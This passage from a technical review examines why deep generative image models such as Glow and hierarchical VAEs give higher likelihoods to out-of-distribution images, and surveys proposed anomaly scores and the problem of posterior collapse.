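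The approximation is crude because the expansion is accurate only near the average image, and real photographs are far from it. The means also differ by up to 38 intensity levels out of 256 in individual dimensions. More importantly, the final formula contains only the variances of single pixels and omits the covariances between neighbours, which make an image smooth or rough.

The likelihood of random noise suggests that these covariances matter. If the noise is uniform over all intensities, its variance on the same scale is about 85 per channel, compared with 59 to 68 for CIFAR-10. The formula then places noise below CIFAR-10 by 1.2 to 4 times as much as it places SVHN above CIFAR-10, depending on the α's. The measured ratio in the ordinary Glow model was about 11. This is not a strict test, because that model is not the constant-volume version, but pixel variance alone does not seem to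 explain why noise gets such a low likelihood. Noise also differs from photographs in that its neighbouring pixels are independent.

### Shared features and predictable pixels

Some experiments show that low-level features carry over between datasets but do not measure how much those features contribute to the likelihood. Havtorn and colleagues trained one hierarchical VAE on FashionMNIST and another on MNIST. They then passed the same images through both inference networks and computed the absolute correlation between the features at each layer. The correlation was strong in the early layers and dropped in later ones.

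This fits the argument but is weak evidence for it, because two networks can extract similar edges without those edges determining the ELBO. The drop in the later layers may also occur simply because separately trained networks arrange the same high-level information differently. Comparing two models trained on the same data from different starting weights would show how much of the drop this explains, but the paper does not report such a comparison.

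The mechanism is clearer in flows. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined RealNVP, a predecessor of Glow. Both models consist of coupling layers. Each coupling layer leaves one part of its input unchanged (x_id) and uses it to transform the other part:

y = ( x_change + t(x_id) ) × exp( s(x_id) )

A neural network computes the shift t and the log-scale s. The log-determinant of the layer is the sum of the values of s, so a large s raises the likelihood. But it also magnifies whatever remains after the shift, and the Gaussian latent density is lower for values of larger magnitude. A large s therefore raises the likelihood on balance only where −t predicts x_change well, so an image gets a high likelihood when the visible pixels predict the hidden ones.

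RealNVP often hides pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so a hidden pixel has visible neighbours on all sides. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a model trained on FashionMNIST also predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits well. The values of s were largest in the background and other areas of uniform colour, where the model only has to predict that a pixel surrounded by black is black.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tried masks that hide the top or bottom half of the image. A network trained on clothes should not be able to predict the top of an unfamiliar digit from its bottom. The first coupling layer predicted its half poorly, but the second and third predicted theirs almost perfectly, even for digits. They attribute this to co-adaptation, in which the first layer encodes information about the top half in the bottom half and the second layer decodes it. The flow can therefore predict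 foreign images well even when neighbouring pixels are hidden.

This shows how a flow can assign high likelihood to images from outside its training distribution. But the evidence is again mostly visual, and it does not measure how much of the difference in likelihood between images comes from local prediction.

### Direct measurements in flows

Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) measured that share more directly in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*. They used the Spearman correlation, which compares how two scores rank the same images. It is the right measure here because the AUROC also depends only on ranks.

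A simple local score correlates above 0.83 with the likelihoods from full Glow models. It takes each pixel's difference from the mean of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, estimates the probability of that difference from a 100-bin histogram, and sums the log-probabilities over the image. The correlation rises above 0.95 when a small Glow is trained on 8 × 8 patches and its log-likelihoods are summed over the 16 separate patches in each image. This patch model can't relate parts of an object that fall in different patches, yet it ranks images in nearly the same order as the full model.

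A further test found that an image's visible content had almost no effect on its likelihood, which depended instead on local statistics. A Fourier transform splits an image into amplitudes, which describe how much fine and coarse variation it contains, and phases, which largely determine where the edges and shapes are. Schirrmeister and colleagues combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The result looked like the image that supplied the phases, but its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with the likelihood of the image that supplied the amplitudes and below 0.05 with that of the image that supplied the phases.

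The training data had surprisingly little effect on the likelihoods. Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images (a large general collection of small pictures, "Tiny" for short) gave likelihoods that correlated above 0.96 for every pair of models. This accounts for the asymmetry between the two directions of the standard test. If every model gives SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10, the result counts as a failure when CIFAR-10 is the normal set and as a success when SVHN is. The AUROC was 0.088 with CIFAR-10 as the normal set and 0.983 with SVHN. Their sum is 1.071, and it would be 1 if the two models ranked all images identically. Most of the apparent success with SVHN as the normal set therefore does not come from training on SVHN.

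The bits per dimension support the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, the model trained on Tiny reached 3.41, a model trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 reached 3.40, and the Tiny model reached 3.36 after further training on CIFAR-10. Tiny contains the CIFAR images, but leaving them out made no substantial difference. Specialising in CIFAR-10 thus lowered the result by at most 0.05 bits per dimension, or about 154 bits per image, whereas the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is over 3,000 bits.

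If the part of the log-likelihood shared across images hides the part specific to the training data, subtracting the shared part should improve detection. Schirrmeister and colleagues subtracted the Tiny model's log-likelihood from the CIFAR-10 model's, which raised the AUROC from 0.088 to 0.939 on SVHN but only from 0.517 to 0.668 on CIFAR-100. The method needs a second dataset that represents images in general, which someone with only normal examples may not have.

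### Dividing the likelihood by scale

The most convincing test uses a single model and no extra data. Glow processes an image at three scales, on grids of 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 positions. After each of the first two scales, half of the values become part of the latent code and the other half continue to the next scale. The log-likelihood is an exact sum of one contribution per scale, each consisting of a latent density and a log-determinant. Schirrmeister and colleagues used each contribution as a score of its own. These are the AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as normal data (LSUN is a large set of scene photographs):

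| Anomalies | Full likelihood | 16 × 16 scale | 8 × 8 scale | 4 × 4 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.088 | 0.070 | 0.135 | 0.929 |
| LSUN | 0.693 | 0.703 | 0.565 | 0.828 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.507 | 0.535 | 0.600 |

The model captured the information that separates SVHN from CIFAR-10, but the two earlier scales outweighed it when the contributions were summed. The last scale holds a quarter of the latent values (768 of 3,072), so the number of dimensions alone does not explain the imbalance. The contributions of the earlier scales also varied over a much wider range. Between models trained on different datasets, the full likelihoods had a mean correlation of 0.99, while the contributions of the last scale had a mean correlation of only 0.26.

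To check what the last scale represents, Schirrmeister and colleagues combined the last-scale values of a CIFAR-10 image with the earlier-scale values of an SVHN image and inverted the network. The last scale alone determined the type of object in the resulting image. However, its AUROC of 0.600 on CIFAR-100 suggests that it captures coarse shape and layout better than finer differences, such as that between a truck and a tractor. It also helped little on brain scans, where the anomalies were scans made with a different type of magnetic resonance imaging. The AUROC there rose from 0.533 to 0.592. Schirrmeister and colleagues had expected it to help less on this task because all the scans show the same kind of object.

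### The role of the architecture

Schirrmeister and colleagues tested whether this weakness depends on the network by replacing the convolutions in Glow, which process each neighbourhood in the same way, with fully connected layers, which have no built-in notion of neighbouring pixels. For models trained on FashionMNIST and tested on detecting MNIST images, the AUROC rose from 0.15 to 0.81, even though the fit to FashionMNIST worsened from 2.9 to 4.8 bits per dimension. The correlation between the likelihoods from models trained on FashionMNIST and on MNIST fell from 0.85 to −0.2. However, the fully connected model was also shallower, with 8 steps per scale instead of 32, and some of its weights stayed at their random starting values, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the convolutions.

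Kirichenko and colleagues kept RealNVP but added a narrow layer to the networks that compute s and t, which limits how much detail these networks can pass on. With FashionMNIST as normal data, the likelihood separated MNIST from it better as this layer became narrower. They also showed that a flow can give one dataset a high likelihood and another a low one when trained explicitly to do so, so the usual failure is not due to a lack of capacity.

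One explanation starts from the fact that the training objective does not fix the density of images from outside the training distribution. A model would score best on the training set by putting all its density on the training images. Real models are far from this and spread some density over other inputs, and the architecture and training procedure determine where it goes. Convolutional flows put much of it on images with predictable local structure.

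All these direct measurements come from flows. For hierarchical VAEs, the feature correlations and the reconstructions fit the same explanation, but Havtorn and colleagues do not report the ELBO divided by layer. Measuring this would take little extra work, because the program already computes the reconstruction term and each layer's log-ratio to get the ELBO. It only has to store them separately and compute an AUROC for each. With bottom-up inference, the results need careful interpretation because only the top layer's term is a true KL divergence, and the lower layers' terms can be negative.

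## Other explanations of the failure and the scores built on them

Researchers have also attributed the reversed likelihoods to input complexity, the geometry of high-dimensional densities, the encoder, the fit of the model and the choice of coordinates. Most of these explanations come with their own anomaly score, which someone building a detector can try even if the explanation is doubtful.

### Input complexity

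In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) attribute the failure to differences in image complexity. They trained Glow and PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and computed the likelihoods of 12 image sets, all resized to the same format. Single-colour images had the highest likelihoods, followed by grey-scale characters and clothes on black backgrounds, and random noise had the lowest. The researchers measured complexity by L(x), the size of the losslessly compressed image in bits per dimension. Across all the sets, the correlation between L(x) and the log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96.

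This probably overstates the effect among ordinary photographs, because single-colour images and noise lie at the extremes of both scales. In a second experiment, Serrà and colleagues averaged noise images over larger and larger blocks, and the likelihood rose with the block size. But averaging also reduces contrast, which confounds the result. Over blocks of 32 × 32 pixels, the standard deviation of uniform noise falls from about 74 intensity levels to about 2, so every image becomes nearly the same mid-grey, which was already known to have a high likelihood. The single-colour images are better evidence because their colours were random.

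To compensate for complexity, Serrà and colleagues subtract it:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Both terms are in bits per dimension, and a high score marks an anomaly. A compressor that encodes an image in b bits implicitly assigns it a probability of 2^(−b), so S compares the trained model with a general model of images. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained a second flow as the general model, whereas a compressor requires no extra data.

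The table lists AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and S computed using the FLIF compressor. TrafficSign contains German road signs, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Anomalies | Likelihood, Glow | File size alone | S, Glow | S, PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.950 | 0.929 |
| TrafficSign | 0.609 | 0.356 | 0.931 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.414 | 0.863 | 0.776 |
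| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.483 | 0.736 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.548 | 0.716 | 0.589 |

On SVHN, file size alone gives almost the same AUROC as the likelihood, which supports the explanation. On TrafficSign and CelebA, the two AUROCs are on opposite sides of 0.5, so the likelihood also carries information that file size lacks.

The AUROC of 0.736 on CIFAR-100 overstates how well S detects anomalies with Glow. Serrà and colleagues took their scores for normal data from training images, and S had an AUROC of 0.618 even on held-out CIFAR-10 photographs, which are not anomalies. With PixelCNN++, the AUROC is 0.514 on the held-out photographs and only 0.535 on CIFAR-100.

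The results also depend on the compressor. With FashionMNIST as normal data and MNIST as anomalies, Glow reached 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. The builder could choose the format with the smallest files, which was almost always FLIF. However, JPEG2000 did better than FLIF on SVHN (0.974 against 0.950), so this rule doesn't always give the best detector.

### Background statistics

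Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute the failure to simple backgrounds. They treat an image as a background plus a "semantic" part that contains the object, and assume the two are independent, so p(x) = p(background) × p(semantic). For a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, the share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its log-likelihood. This would favor thin digits, which leave more of the image black than coats do.

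Their remedy is a second model with the same architecture. They train it on copies of the normal images after replacing a random share of the pixels, usually 10 to 20%, with other values. The noise destroys the objects but keeps the overall statistics. With the sign chosen so that high values mark anomalies, the score is

S(x) = log p_background(x) − log p(x)

If both models fit the background equally well, its contribution cancels. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, the mean AUROC over ten runs rose from 0.089 to 0.994. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it rose from 0.095 to 0.930, but the standard error was 0.042, so single runs must have varied a lot.

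Ren and colleagues also found the problem outside images. They trained a recurrent network on DNA fragments of 250 letters from ten classes of bacteria, all discovered before 2011, and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. The likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C, a crude statistic that varies widely between bacteria. The likelihood had an AUROC of 0.626, and the likelihood ratio raised this to 0.755.

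Ren and colleagues tuned the method's two settings, the amount of noise and the strength of a penalty on large weights, using anomalies from different sources than the test anomalies. They used notMNIST for the clothing model, grey-scale CIFAR-10 for the photographs and bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 for the DNA. They report that simulated anomalies can also be used to tune the noise, but their main results relied on the tuning anomalies above as well as normal examples.

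### Typical sets

The likelihoods could also be right and the threshold wrong. In many dimensions, the region of highest density can contain almost no probability. A standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at the mean, but nearly all samples lie about √3072 ≈ 55 away from it. Their log-density is about 1,536 nats below the peak, with a standard deviation of only 39. A point at the mean is therefore extremely unusual even though no point has a higher density. The typical set consists of the points whose −log p(x) is close to its average, the entropy H.

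Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suspect that SVHN occupies a similar position under a model of CIFAR-10. Such a model never generates images that look like SVHN, although it gives them high likelihoods. Their test takes a batch of M inputs from the same source and computes

S = | (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H |

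so that unusually high and unusually low likelihoods both count. They estimate H from the training images and set the threshold by drawing many batches of size M from held-out normal images.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and about 1% false alarms, the test flagged 42% of pairs of SVHN images and every batch of ten. With a VAE trained on FashionMNIST, it flagged 37% of pairs of MNIST digits and 94% of batches of ten. Most detectors have to judge one input at a time. Serrà and colleagues tried a single-image version with Glow, using the distance between an image's log-likelihood and the average, and obtained an AUROC of 0.845 on SVHN but only 0.576 on CIFAR-100 and 0.458 on CelebA. (Their comparison of methods lists AUROCs of 0.140 and 0.420 for the typicality test, but these appear to be the shares of flagged pairs from the original paper, which are not AUROCs.)

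Large batches do not help if anomalies and normal data have the same likelihoods. Nalisnick and colleagues found this with a Glow model trained on CelebA, where the log-likelihoods of both CIFAR datasets peak at nearly the same value as those of the faces. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST had the same problem with notMNIST, and the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 notMNIST images. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged about 20% of batches of 150 CIFAR-100 images.

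Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, therefore measure typicality with several statistics at once. They compute statistics T_1, …, T_D of each training image from a trained model. These can include the likelihood and the terms that make it up. They estimate how often each value occurs with a smoothed histogram q_d, and score a new input by

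S(x) = − Σ log q_d( T_d(x) )

The sum assumes that the statistics are independent, so the paper also offers a version that uses a one-class support vector machine, which learns a joint boundary around the normal values.

The lowest latent layer's part of the KL term varies enough to hide a change in the top layer's part. A separate statistic for each layer could help, because the top layer's statistic would still reflect that change.

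Morningstar and colleagues also derive a bound for a single normal input:

P( |−log q(x) − H(p)| > ε ) ≤ ( KL(p‖q)² + Var[log q(x)] ) / ε²

Here p is the true distribution and q the fitted one. Maximum-likelihood training reduces only the divergence, not the variance. For a batch, the variance term is divided by the batch size, which fits the typicality test's better results on larger batches. The bound limits false alarms on normal data but not missed anomalies. Morningstar and colleagues report the best results among unsupervised detectors on established hard dataset pairs, using both Glow and a VAE. They combine statistics because several gave indistinguishable values of the bound, so they could not tell from normal data which was most informative.

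### Poor inference on foreign inputs

In a VAE, the encoder is another possible culprit, because it has only learned to approximate the posterior for normal images. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) turn this into a score called likelihood regret. For each new input, they keep the decoder fixed and optimise the encoder for that input alone. The score is the improvement in the bound:

LR(x) = max_q ELBO(x; q) − ELBO(x; trained encoder)

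In the earlier example with two latent values, the uninformative encoder had an ELBO of −0.916 and the best possible encoder had −0.693, so the regret would be 0.223 nats. The subtraction cancels the log-likelihood and leaves the part of the encoder's error that optimisation can remove, so a smooth image does not automatically get a low score.

Poor inference has the same weakness as a loose bound as an explanation of the reversal, because flows fail too and a poor approximation would lower the ELBOs of SVHN rather than raise them. Likelihood regret is better understood as a new source of evidence than as a repair of the likelihood. It requires a separate optimisation for every input, and it may be small for foreign images if the encoder handles them well. This could plausibly happen in models with a large lowest layer, since the hierarchical VAE of Havtorn and colleagues reconstructed digits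 about as well as the clothes it was trained on.

### Disagreement between models

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, start from the fact that the training data do not fix the density of foreign images. Independently trained models might then disagree about anomalies and agree about normal data. Their score borrows the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), a penalised measure of fit from Bayesian statistics. With the sign chosen so that high values mark anomalies, it is

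S(x) = Var[ log p(x) ] − E[ log p(x) ]

where the variance and the mean are taken over an ensemble of models. Choi and colleagues reported AUROCs of 1.000 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, 0.997 against CelebA and 0.766 on FashionMNIST against MNIST.

Other groups did not reproduce these results. Using five PixelCNN++ models, Ren and colleagues measured a WAIC score of 0.221 on FashionMNIST versus MNIST. On DNA, WAIC performed about the same as the likelihood from a single model (0.628 and 0.626). Nalisnick and colleagues report that they could not replicate the original performance, and say there is no rigorous argument for why WAIC should measure how well an input fits a model.

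The outcome may be so unstable because small differences in training could decide whether the ensemble's variance outweighs the difference in log-likelihood. Under Glow, the average SVHN image has a log-likelihood about 2,289 nats above the average CIFAR-10 image. If the models agreed perfectly on CIFAR-10, the variance would outweigh this difference once the standard deviation across models on SVHN exceeded √2289 ≈ 48 nats, which is only 0.022 bits per dimension. Measuring log-likelihood in bits instead of nats lowers this threshold to 0.019 bits per dimension, because the variance scales with the square of the unit and the mean scales linearly.

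### Estimation error and the volume of simple images

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2021) doubt that a perfect density model would have the same problem. If normal and anomalous data can produce the same images, the ratio P/Q is a better score than the true density P, where Q is the density of the anomalies. Montazeran and Köthe restate this construction. A "model" proportional to P/Q would describe the normal data badly but still rank inputs at least as well as P. But such overlap seems implausible for the standard dataset pairs, since a person can tell a house number from a frog, and Zhang and colleagues consider estimation error the more likely cause.

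This conflicts with the entropy argument of Kim, Phee and Yoon, in which a perfect model of P can give anomalies a higher average likelihood than normal data. That requires KL(Q‖P) to be finite, but it is infinite if some anomalies are impossible under P. The earlier estimate of 0.332 bits per dimension for this divergence came from trained Glow models, so it describes Glow's density rather than the true distribution of photographs.

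A very small modelling error is enough to cause the failure. Suppose a model is a mixture that gives 99% weight to a perfect model of CIFAR-10 and 1% to a model of SVHN. The 1% lowers the log-likelihood of each CIFAR-10 photograph by about 0.01 nats, too little to measure in a test score. Yet each SVHN image scores only log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits worse than it would under a dedicated SVHN model. With the Glow figures for the two sets, SVHN would need 2.06 bits per dimension and CIFAR-10 about 3.46, so the mixture would still assign SVHN the higher likelihood. The proposed remedy is a better density model, but the usual measure of quality, average bits per dimension, cannot show whether a model has reduced this error.

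By the same arithmetic, a model can assign images a high density while giving them almost no total probability. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 needs about 1,020 more bits to encode an SVHN image than the one trained on SVHN. A model that put only 2^(−1020) of its probability on SVHN-like images could therefore give them the observed likelihoods, but would in practice never generate one.

This is possible because simple images fill very little volume. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, describe the volume through the local intrinsic dimension (LID), the number of independent directions in which the data can vary around a given point. A region with a low LID is thin in all other directions, so even a negligible probability produces a high density there. As Montazeran and Köthe summarise the resulting rule, it treats an input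 as

- anomalous if its likelihood is low,
- anomalous if its likelihood is high but its LID is low, and
- normal if both are high.

The rule needs a second threshold and an LID estimate for every input. Like the complexity scores, it is also likely to miss anomalies that are about as complex as the training data. CIFAR-100 photographs compress to about the same size as CIFAR-10 photographs (file size gives an AUROC of 0.483), and there is no obvious reason for their intrinsic dimensions to differ much.

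### The choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object to density scores even when the model is exact. If an invertible function f re-expresses an input as y = f(x), then in one dimension

p_Y(y) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

so the density depends on the coordinates. Let f be the cumulative distribution function of x. Then y is uniform between 0 and 1, every possible input has density 1, and a perfect model of y can't rank any of them. No information has been lost, since f is invertible. For images, Montazeran and Köthe give the choice between RGB and HSV, two ways of encoding colour, as an example of an arbitrary decision that could change the scores.

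Ratios of two densities avoid this problem because the factor |f′(x)| cancels. This supports the scores of Ren et al. and Serrà et al., although each needs a suitable second model. But the objection is a limited explanation of the observed failures. It does not predict that smooth images in particular should get high likelihoods, and it does not apply to probabilities of discrete values. PixelCNN also shows the reversal, even though it assigns each possible 8-bit image a probability that stays the same under any invertible relabelling.

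### Detection and density estimation as different questions

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) mainly criticize detectors built from classifiers, but they extend the criticism to generative models. A detector should estimate the probability that an input is anomalous. By Bayes' theorem, this probability depends on p(x|OOD)/p(x), and a generative model provides only p(x).

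In their example, normal data come from a Gaussian N(0, 1), anomalies come from N(2, 1), and the model is N(μ, 1). With μ = 0, the model matches the normal data exactly, and its likelihood ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving μ below 0, away from the anomalies, improves detection even though the model fits the normal data less well. At μ = −1 the AUROC is 0.919, and as μ goes to −∞ it approaches 0.921, the best possible value, while the model's divergence from the true distribution grows without limit.

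The example depends on which side the anomalies are on. If they came from N(−2, 1) instead, the exact model's AUROC would still be 0.855, but the AUROC would be 0.5 at μ = −1 and approach 0.079 as μ goes to −∞. Someone who has only normal data can't know which way to move the model, so the exact fit remains a sensible choice. The example still shows that a better density model is not necessarily a better detector.

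Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real data. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians, one per class, to the features that a ResNet-50 classifier computes for ImageNet photographs. As they moved the covariance matrices from the fitted values towards the identity matrix, the fit to normal data got worse but detection steadily improved. Among RealNVP models of different sizes trained on CelebA, those that assigned higher likelihood to faces were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

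### Partly trained flows

If fit and detection can diverge, a model might detect best before training ends. Montazeran and Köthe tested this with a score based on gradients. For each layer l of a Glow model with parameters θ_l, they compute

S_l(x) = log ‖ ∇_θ_l log p(x) ‖²

which measures how strongly the input would change that layer's parameters in one training step. They fit a Gaussian to each S_l on normal images held out from training, and add up the negative log-densities of a new input over all layers.

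With SVHN as normal data, training for 10 epochs (passes through the training set) gave a higher AUROC on all four anomaly sets than training for 250, e.g. 0.977 against 0.924 on CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, training for 100 epochs instead of 250 raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.819 to 0.865 but lowered it on 32-pixel ImageNet photographs from 0.700 to 0.589. The best stopping point differed between training sets, and finding it would require anomalies to test on.

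The plain likelihood showed a smaller effect of the same kind. For CIFAR-10 against German road signs, its AUROC fell from 0.631 after 50 epochs to 0.550 at the end of training. Early stopping may help where the two likelihood distributions overlap but not where they are far apart, which would be consistent with the earlier finding that no checkpoint ranked CIFAR-10 and SVHN correctly. Montazeran and Köthe infer that detection relies mainly on textures and colours, which the models learn early.

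### Adding noise to raise entropy

If anomalies get high likelihoods because they have low entropy, adding noise to them should lower their likelihoods. Kim and Yoon (2026) tested this in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* by adding Gaussian noise only to SVHN images and scoring them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The AUROC rose steadily with the amount of noise and approached 1 once the standard deviation passed about 0.01.

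In use, a detector receives inputs without labels showing which ones to perturb. Kim and Yoon's method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), therefore uses a network pretrained on a large image collection to set the amount of noise for each input. It compares the network's features for the input with those of all the normal training images, takes the highest cosine similarity λ, and adds noise with standard deviation α(1 − λ), where α sets the overall strength. The score is the likelihood of the noisy image. Kim and Yoon report that this corrected the ordering across ten pairs of datasets.

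Detection worked about as well when they then discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise. This is strong evidence that Glow's likelihood follows entropy closely. It also undermines the case for including the flow in the detector. In that setup the score depends on the image only through λ, so any ability to recognise anomalies comes from the pretrained features. The obvious comparison is with a detector that uses λ directly as the score, without a flow.

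### Relation to low-level dominance

The complexity and background explanations are largely the same claim as low-level dominance, described by properties of the image instead of parts of the model. Smooth regions and empty backgrounds are locally predictable, which makes them easy to compress and raises their likelihood. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) connects complexity to low-level detail in diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images in steps. In these models, the complexity of the input strongly affects the terms of the bound at low noise levels, where only fine detail is missing. The entropy experiments are also consistent with this account.

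The explanations based on intrinsic dimension and estimation error are compatible with low-level dominance for a different reason. They address how a model can give foreign images a high density at all, and low-level dominance explains why images with predictable local detail are the ones that receive it.

The typical-set explanation is compatible with low-level dominance as a description of SVHN under a CIFAR-10 model, but it implies a different remedy, a two-sided threshold on the full likelihood. If that threshold were enough, there would be no need to separate high-level from low-level information. The coinciding histograms suggest it is not enough, as does the weak result on CIFAR-100, where local statistics match and only content differs. The density-of-states method is closer to low-level dominance because it can score the parts of the likelihood separately. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and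 Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, similarly object that corrections such as likelihood ratios, WAIC and typicality tests all rely on one or a few numbers derived from the overall likelihood and ignore the information inside the model.

Two explanations compete more directly with low-level dominance. If poor inference causes the failure, the fault lies in the encoder rather than in the weight given to local detail. WAIC depends on models assigning different likelihoods to anomalies, but Schirrmeister and colleagues found that even flows trained on different datasets rank images almost identically, as one would expect if they all mostly measured the same local detail. The coordinate argument neither supports nor contradicts low-level dominance, because it concerns what any density score can guarantee, not which images will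 cause failures.

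## Training a hierarchy whose upper layers carry information

An anomaly score can use the upper latent layers only if those layers depend on the image. Ordinary training often leads to posterior collapse, where they carry no information about the image, so a detector's designer has to prevent this before choosing a score.

### Why the upper layers collapse

Maaløe and colleagues explain collapse by separating the top layer's cost from the rest of the ELBO. With bottom-up inference,

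ELBO = E_q[ log p(x, z1, …, z(L−1)|zL) / q(z1, …, z(L−1)|x) ] − E_q[ KL( q(zL|z(L−1)) ‖ p(zL) ) ]

The second term penalizes any information in zL. The first term improves only if that information helps the model predict the layers below. If the lower layers work equally well without it, the objective is best when q(zL|z(L−1)) equals the prior.

A two-layer example shows when an upper layer is worth having. Suppose z1 has two coordinates, which the model treats as independent given z2. Across images, their inferred values are jointly Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation 0.8. Without z2, the model must treat them as independent. With z2, it can model each coordinate as √0.8 × z2 plus independent noise, which reproduces the correlation exactly. If the encoder is also exact, predicting z1 then takes 1.61 fewer nats per image and encoding z2 takes 1.10, for a net gain of 0.51. If the correlation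 were 0.1, the gain would be only 0.005 nats, and a small error in the encoder would make collapse the better option. If z1 had only one coordinate, there would be no gain.

A strong decoder makes collapse more likely because it can model more of the data without the latent variables. Maaløe and colleagues trained several models on sentences from novels. An LSTM (a recurrent network that predicts each word from the preceding ones) without latent variables reached 41.49 nats per sentence, better than any of the models that added latent variables to it.

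Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with An Adaptive Likelihood Ratio on Informative Hierarchical VAE* (2022), describe the cost in terms of mutual information, which measures how much z reveals about x. (This is a different group from Li, Lu and colleagues, who criticised detection methods in 2025.) Averaged over the training images, the KL term for the layers above k is

E_x[ KL( q(z>k|x) ‖ p(z>k) ) ] = I(x; z>k) + KL( q(z>k) ‖ p(z>k) )

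where z>k stands for those layers and q(z>k) is their inferred distribution averaged over all images. They conclude that maximising the ELBO works against mutual information. This is only true of the KL term, since the reconstruction term rewards the same information whenever the decoder needs it.

### What collapse does to detection

If a layer has collapsed, the encoder returns the same distribution over that layer's latents for a shoe, a shirt and a handwritten digit. The layer's part of the KL term is zero for all of them. A reconstruction that relies on this layer alone is a random sample from the model, so normal images are reconstructed as badly as anomalies.

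Li and colleagues showed this with a five-layer VAE trained on FashionMNIST. When they inferred only the top three layers from the image, the model gave digits the structure of clothes but still reconstructed clothes as themselves, a difference that is useful for detection. When they inferred only the top one or two layers, clothes and digits had almost the same reconstructions, which in one version of the model were mostly T-shirts.

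They connect this to the LLR^(>k) score, the ELBO minus a bound in which only the layers above k come from the image. If the encoder approximates the posterior well, the score is approximately

E_q(z>k|x)[ KL( p(z≤k|z>k) ‖ q(z≤k|z>k, x) ) ]

This score measures the difference between the lower-layer values that the model predicts from the upper layers and those that the encoder infers from the image. If the upper layers carry information, the difference should be small for clothes and large for digits. If they have collapsed, the model predicts the values for a random garment, so the difference is large for nearly every image and the scores of the two groups overlap.

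### Checking each layer during training

The simplest check is to plot each layer's part of the KL term, averaged over a batch, against the training epoch. A curve that falls to zero and stays there indicates a collapsed layer. Maaløe and colleagues plotted these curves for three models trained on CIFAR-10. In a 15-layer ladder VAE, which infers its layers top-down, only the lowest seven layers were active, and the upper eight, which would be the most useful for anomaly detection, carried no information.

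A curve above zero is weaker evidence that a layer is useful, because the mutual-information formula has a second term, which is positive whenever the average inferred distribution differs from the prior. An encoder that returned a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 for every image would have a KL of 2 nats and no information about any of them. Two further checks are useful and need only normal data. One is whether the inferred means vary between images, and the other is how reconstructions of held-out normal images look when only the upper layers are inferred.

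### BIVA's ablation on CIFAR-10

Maaløe and colleagues extended the ladder VAE with skip connections in the generative model and a second, bottom-up inference path. They call the model with only the skip connections LVAE+ and the model with both additions BIVA.

| Model | Latent layers | Parameters (millions) | Bits/dim on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder VAE | 15 | 72.4 | 3.60 |
| LVAE+ | 15 | 73.4 | 3.41 |
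| LVAE+ | 29 | 119.7 | 3.45 |
| BIVA | 15 | 103.0 | 3.12 |

The skip connections made all 15 layers active and lowered the bound by 0.19 bits per dimension, about 584 bits per image, with hardly any extra parameters. Bidirectional inference lowered the bound by another 0.29 bits per dimension. BIVA has 40% more parameters than the 15-layer LVAE+ and samples 29 latent variables per image, so its advantage might have come from size or depth. The 29-layer LVAE+ controls for both, since it has the same number of sampling steps as BIVA and more parameters. Its bound was slightly worse than that of the 15-layer version.

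The skip connections seem to be the more important change for a detector, because they were enough to activate the upper layers. But the ablation measured only density estimation, not detection.

### How BIVA infers its latent variables

BIVA infers the bottom-up (BU) and top-down (TD) halves of its layers, and the undivided top layer, in this order:

1. A block of convolutional layers computes features from the image, and the program samples z1^BU from them.
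2. The next block receives z1^BU together with the features beneath it, and the program samples z2^BU. This continues up to z(L−1)^BU.
3. The program samples the top layer zL from the features that have reached the top.
4. The generative network computes features from zL on the way down. The encoder combines these with the bottom-up features stored at level L−1, and the program samples z(L−1)^TD.
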